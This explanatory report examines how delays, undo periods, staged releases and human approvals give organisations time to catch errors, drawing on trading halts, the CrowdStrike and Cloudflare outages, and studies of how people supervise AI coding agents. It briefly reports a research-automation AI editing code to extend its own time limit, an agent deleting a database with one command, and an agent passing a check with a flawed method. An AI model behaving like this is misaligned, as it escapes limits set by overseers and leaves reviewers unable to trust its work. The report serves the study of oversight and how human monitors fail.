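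Darius and colleagues derived eight of their 17 risks from two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare offices. Real cases, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, inspired parts of both scenarios, but the interacting agents were hypothetical. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, likewise presented its error cascade as a possible mechanism rather than a measured one.

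### From simulated teams to deployed ones

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents across business functions. When companies did divide work among agents, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full original request. The main exception was coding tools, which already start several worker agents in parallel. Long chains in which errors could build up therefore seem uncommon outside software.

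However, agents that work for different employees already share documents, calendars and code, so *Worse Together* is the more relevant experiment for most offices. It is good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource when nobody sets priorities. The size of the loss probably won't carry over, because the experiment's scenarios guarantee scarcity and many real workplaces have a manager or a rule that settles priorities. In several of the experiment's settings, clear instructions were enough to close the gap.

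The sepsis result has narrower support because it comes from one company's models, working in teams of nine on a task with incompatible goals. Real projects also have conflicting goals, and dividing a job into parts is common, so other teams may well fail to check the whole. A hospital would presumably test such a program before using it, though the simulated teams often did not.

These experiments scored the final result and had no person supervising the agents. They provide evidence about how often groups of agents go wrong, but little about how long people would have had to notice and reverse the outcome. A flawed sepsis program might wait weeks for approval, while a restaurant may start cooking a mistaken group order within minutes.

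## Do added delays, undo periods and human approvals give the time back?

A restaurant could wait ten minutes before cooking a group's order, so that an agent that ordered too early could still correct the mistake. Organizations can add slack on purpose in six main ways.

| Method | Effect on recovery | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before an action takes effect | Lengthens time available | Urgent actions are late too | Nobody checks during the wait |
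| Undo period after it takes effect | Lengthens time available | Storage, and others cannot yet rely on the result | The effects have left the system, or one route has no undo |
| Limit on the rate of action | Lengthens time available, because harm grows more slowly | Slower work in busy periods | A single action does all the harm |
| Release in stages | Lengthens time available for later groups; with monitoring, also shortens noticing | Later groups wait for the benefit | The fault appears late, or a change skips the stages |
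| Separation of systems | Lengthens time available by slowing or stopping the spread | Duplicate equipment and more coordination | The parts still share something |
| Human approval | Lengthens time available while the action waits; can shorten noticing | People's time and attention | People approve without checking, or a backlog builds up |

Most of these methods do little about the time needed, and extra time helps only if a person or a program finds the error before it runs out. Suppose that half of all errors of some kind come to light within *h* days, half of the rest in the next *h* days, and so on. The share noticed within an undo period of *T* days is then

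1 − 0.5^(*T*/*h*).

If *h* is one day, a 48-hour undo period like Railway's covers 75 percent of errors, and a week covers 99 percent. If *h* is 30 days, as it might be for a few wrong prices in a large database, 48 hours covers less than 5 percent. A company choosing an undo period needs to know how long its errors usually stay hidden, which may have little to do with how fast its agents work.

When nobody can reverse an action, a waiting period is possible but an undo period is not. The "undo send" button in many email programs really uses a waiting period, because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it.

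A rate limit works best when harm builds up steadily, as it did at Knight Capital, where halving the rate would have doubled the time before losses reached any given size. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to one command. The limit also works only if the agent cannot change it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test by the company Sakana AI of a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

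### Trading halts and the rush to sell

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Unlike the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010, a 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news and reconsider.

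The first halts under these rules came in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges, their industry regulator and advisers from trading firms, describes them. The market opens at 9:30 a.m.

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Day's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
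| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism stopped more than 9,000 stocks each time, and all the stocks in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Chicago futures exchange did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute later.

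The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. Volatility could have fallen without the halts, and the group was partly judging its own members' rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts. It found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but also that people bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. Halts are supposed to bring buyers back, so the increased buying is moderate evidence that the time was useful.

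A trading halt may also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this "magnet effect" with a mathematical model. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell beforehand. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell.

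Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a test of the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and further price drops became more likely. Volatility rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. But alarming news could both push the market toward the threshold and make it more volatile, so the pattern does not prove that fear of the halt was responsible.

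The WFE, the international industry body for exchanges, found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed rather than settling at 7 percent. But fear of a halt could still have sped up the fall to 7 percent. March 2020 is a weak test either way, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush.

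Trading halts seem most likely to backfire when ordinary bad days can set them off. In January 2016, China introduced a halt triggered by a 5 percent market move. It was triggered on two of the first four days and soon abolished. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts did not stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. In the United States, the first halt under the older rules came in October 1997, after a fall of only about 4.5 percent. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. The industry later suspected that setting the two thresholds so close together had encouraged people to sell between them.

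Hui Chen, one of the model's developers, would set thresholds well outside a market's normal movements and would consider signs that trading had stopped working properly, as well as prices. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Companies that freeze software changes may see a similar magnet effect if staff who know a freeze starts on Friday rush their changes through on Thursday.

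### An update that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its software in stages when one of its updates crashed customers' Windows computers on July 19, 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the update that caused the crash was of a second kind, which told the software what new attacks looked like and went to all customers at once. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked. A bug in the program that checked this one let faulty data through.

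CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by July 29, so restoration took about ten days.

A crash is easy to notice, so even a short trial on a few computers would probably have revealed this fault. CrowdStrike's customers had thought they could protect themselves by staying a version behind, but the fault arrived in a type of update that this choice did not cover. Similarly, Railway's undo period did not cover what happened to PocketOS. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company has since added further stages and checks for the type of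 update that carried the fault.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for many other companies and filters out attacks. On November 18, 2025, it sent a faulty file to its whole network. The file helps Cloudflare's software recognize automated visitors, and Cloudflare regenerated it every five minutes. A database change made the file list many items twice. This put the file over the software's limit of 200 items, and the software failed.

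According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline, errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected them three minutes later. Engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped producing new copies at 14:24 and restored most traffic at 14:30. They therefore spent about two of the three hours working out the cause, and for part of that time they suspected an attack.

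They made this mistake for two reasons. First, Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, and only the updated part produced bad files. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated, so the gradual release of one component made a fault in another harder to diagnose. Second, Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time by coincidence. Because the company hosted it separately so that it would survive such a failure, an attack on both seemed more likely.

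The second outage came on December 5, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes. Engineers released the first, which let its filter inspect larger requests, in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they made a second change to switch it off, using a system that updates every server within seconds. They did this with a "kill switch", a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, which nobody had applied to that type of rule before. The switch exposed an error that had been in the code for years, which affected about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

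Perrow had warned that safety devices can cause accidents, and in this case the device was a tool for stopping other failures quickly. But the known remedy was to release such changes in stages, which Cloudflare had begun to do after the November outage and had not finished.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with monitoring and automatic reversal. It had also begun to separate its systems by customer group, so that some changes reach customers on free plans first. This reduces the total harm from a faulty change but shifts part of the risk to those customers. If Cloudflare's software receives a file it cannot read, the software now keeps using the last good one.

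Cloudflare also found that it had depended on its own products to repair its network. It gave staff backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practiced using it in April 2026. Such practice shortens the time a repair takes, which separating access from Cloudflare's products does not do by itself.

### Why security updates go out fast

Both companies had good reason to send these changes quickly, because attackers change their methods and customers are exposed until the new protection arrives. TechInformed reports that the React flaw had a severity rating of 10.0 and let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in. Delaying a release to check it can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it.

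A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An update would protect a million computers from an attack that breaks into 50 of them an hour, but the update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing every computer that receives it. The company can send it to everyone at once, or to 1 percent first and to the rest an hour later if nothing goes wrong.

- The trial prevents an average of 0.001 × 990,000 = 990 crashes.
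- It leaves 99 percent of the computers exposed for an extra hour, which allows about 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 break-ins.

The two are equally harmful if one break-in is 20 times as bad as one crash. If attackers broke into 500 computers an hour, a break-in would need to be only twice as bad as a crash. The best trial length therefore depends on how active attackers are, and a company that uses the same schedule for every update will sometimes be too slow and sometimes too hasty. A ten-minute trial would allow only a sixth as many break-ins and might still reveal an immediate crash, but it would not reveal a slow defect like the one behind Microsoft's outage.

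### How carefully people check agents

Human approvers can let urgent, harmless actions through and stop dangerous ones, but published figures suggest that they often do not look closely enough to judge each case. The figures come mainly from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default used to ask permission before each action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped only 13.6 percent of these commands,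 and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check, itself an AI system, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The testers mostly stopped commands that the check would also have stopped, so they were a poor backup as well as a poor first defense.

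The testers knew they were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also sells the product and used the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automatic check. Low stakes don't explain the drop during a session as well, because the testers had little at stake early on too.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Some will have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, but they were still reading it.

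Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may simply give the agent longer tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger, including the 17 percent made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

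### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that people who supervise automation lose practice. Agents add a steady stream of approval requests, which people learn to accept quickly. If a developer trains an agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and people may check even less.

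They cite an observational study of doctors, which suggested that using AI in colonoscopies might reduce their skill, and another study that measured weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. The most relevant study is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, which examined developers who supervise coding agents. Even experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

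This makes a decline in attention during a session quite credible, and Anthropic's experiment supports it. The long-term loss of skill is less certain for people supervising agents, because writing an essay is very different from supervising a program, and we can't infer from weaker brain connectivity how many errors someone will miss. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis that nobody has yet demonstrated in an agent.

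Passi and Singh make a different argument, which holds even for an alert, skilled supervisor. They say that to oversee an agent, people need to know what it can and cannot do, see its actions, have control over it, and have a chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide the last of these, for example with a pause button, because it is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. But a person who cannot tell what the agent is doing will not know when to pause it.

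In one example, a team of five agents answered a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them.

In another example, from a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies but measured only one fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the researchers found the error only by examining the agent's method. A reviewer who checks only results would approve the same method for the next set of flies, where it might give a badly wrong answer.

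One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine shows results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long task. The objection still has some force, because experienced users of Claude Code do seem to supervise differently from new ones. Passi co-wrote all three of these works, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies.

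Mitchell and colleagues propose ways for people to make fewer but better decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. A reviewer could record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Organizations could enforce breaks and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors among the agent's actions, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans, and reassign reviewers who miss them. Planting errors would measure how well approval works, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the data to monitor staff.

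### A reviewer with 60 changes an hour

Suppose an agent makes 60 consequential changes an hour, and each takes effect at once. A reviewer checks them afterward in order and needs two minutes for each. Both work eight hours a day, and the reviewer takes no breaks.

The agent creates 120 minutes of review work every hour, so the reviewer can check only half of its changes. At the end of the first day, the agent has made 480 changes and the reviewer has checked 240. Checking the rest would take another full day. If the agent also ran overnight, it would make 1,440 changes in 24 hours and leave 1,200 unreviewed, which is 40 hours of review work.

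The delay grows even if the agent works only during the day. The reviewer doesn't reach a change made at the end of the second day until the end of the fourth, exactly 48 hours later. For changes made from the third day on, a 48-hour undo period expires before anyone looks at them. Requiring approval in advance would prevent this but slow the agent to 30 changes an hour.

The reviewer could instead approve only irreversible changes, before they take effect, and leave the rest to automatic checks and the undo period. The waits below use the earlier queue formula for the engineer who checks alarms, and again assume irregular arrivals.

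| Share of changes that are irreversible | Reviews per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | Over capacity | Grows without limit |
| 40% | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 10% | 6 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 0.8% | About 0.5 | 1.6% | 2 seconds |

The last row uses Anthropic's finding that only 0.8 percent of a large sample of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Claude judged each action on its own, and most were minor, so the share among consequential changes is probably higher. Even at 10 percent, the reviewer has plenty of time. The review rate also affects how soon someone reaches 50 reviews, by which point Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. That takes less than two hours at 30 changes an hour and more than eight at six an hour.

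The arrangement assumes that two minutes is enough to understand an irreversible change and that someone has sorted the changes correctly. If each irreversible change took half an hour to understand, as the log about presidents' birthplaces did, six an hour would need three reviewers working without pause. The PocketOS deletion suggests that an agent's own opinion is a poor basis for sorting. A fixed list of commands that always need approval is safer, though it will omit any danger its writers did not foresee.

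### Can added slack survive competition?

Every method in the first table slows somebody down or costs money, so a company that drops one may gain an advantage over companies that keep it. Passi and Singh observe that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. Individual users also remove approval steps. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Companies whose staff used the automatic check completed about 25 percent more code changes, though more productive teams may have adopted it sooner.

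Rules can protect slack by imposing the same delay on everyone. An exchange that stopped trading alone in a crash would lose business to the others, so all US stock exchanges must stop together. This rule has lasted since 1988, although the exchanges have changed the thresholds several times and the halts are now much shorter than the original one and two hours. But a rule protects only the area it covers. In March 2020, for example, about 4,400 futures and options contracts changed hands in Chicago between the automatic halts and the manual ones.

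Technical defaults can protect slack inside a company. Before Cloudflare's two outages, its teams could release configuration changes in stages, but this took each team considerable work, and many didn't do it. Staged release is now the default for these changes, and an AI system compares new code with the company's written rules and sends possible violations to a person. A hurried engineer now has to make an effort to remove the delay rather than to add it. Defaults are weaker than rules, because a company under pressure can change its own defaults. Anthropic changed one in August 2026, when it stopped asking most individual users to approve each action. If its experiment is right, the change replaced a delay that had caught few dangerous commands with a better check.

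Undo periods should be the easiest slack to keep because they let an agent act immediately. Their main expense is storage, so competitors gain little by removing them. Waiting periods and human approvals need more protection, which existing rules are not well designed to provide. The European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems and override them, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do so at each decision. The reviewer with 60 changes an hour might satisfy a rule that only required a person to be present. A rule that set a minimum undo period, or required companies to publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch, would be harder to satisfy without preserving some time to recover.
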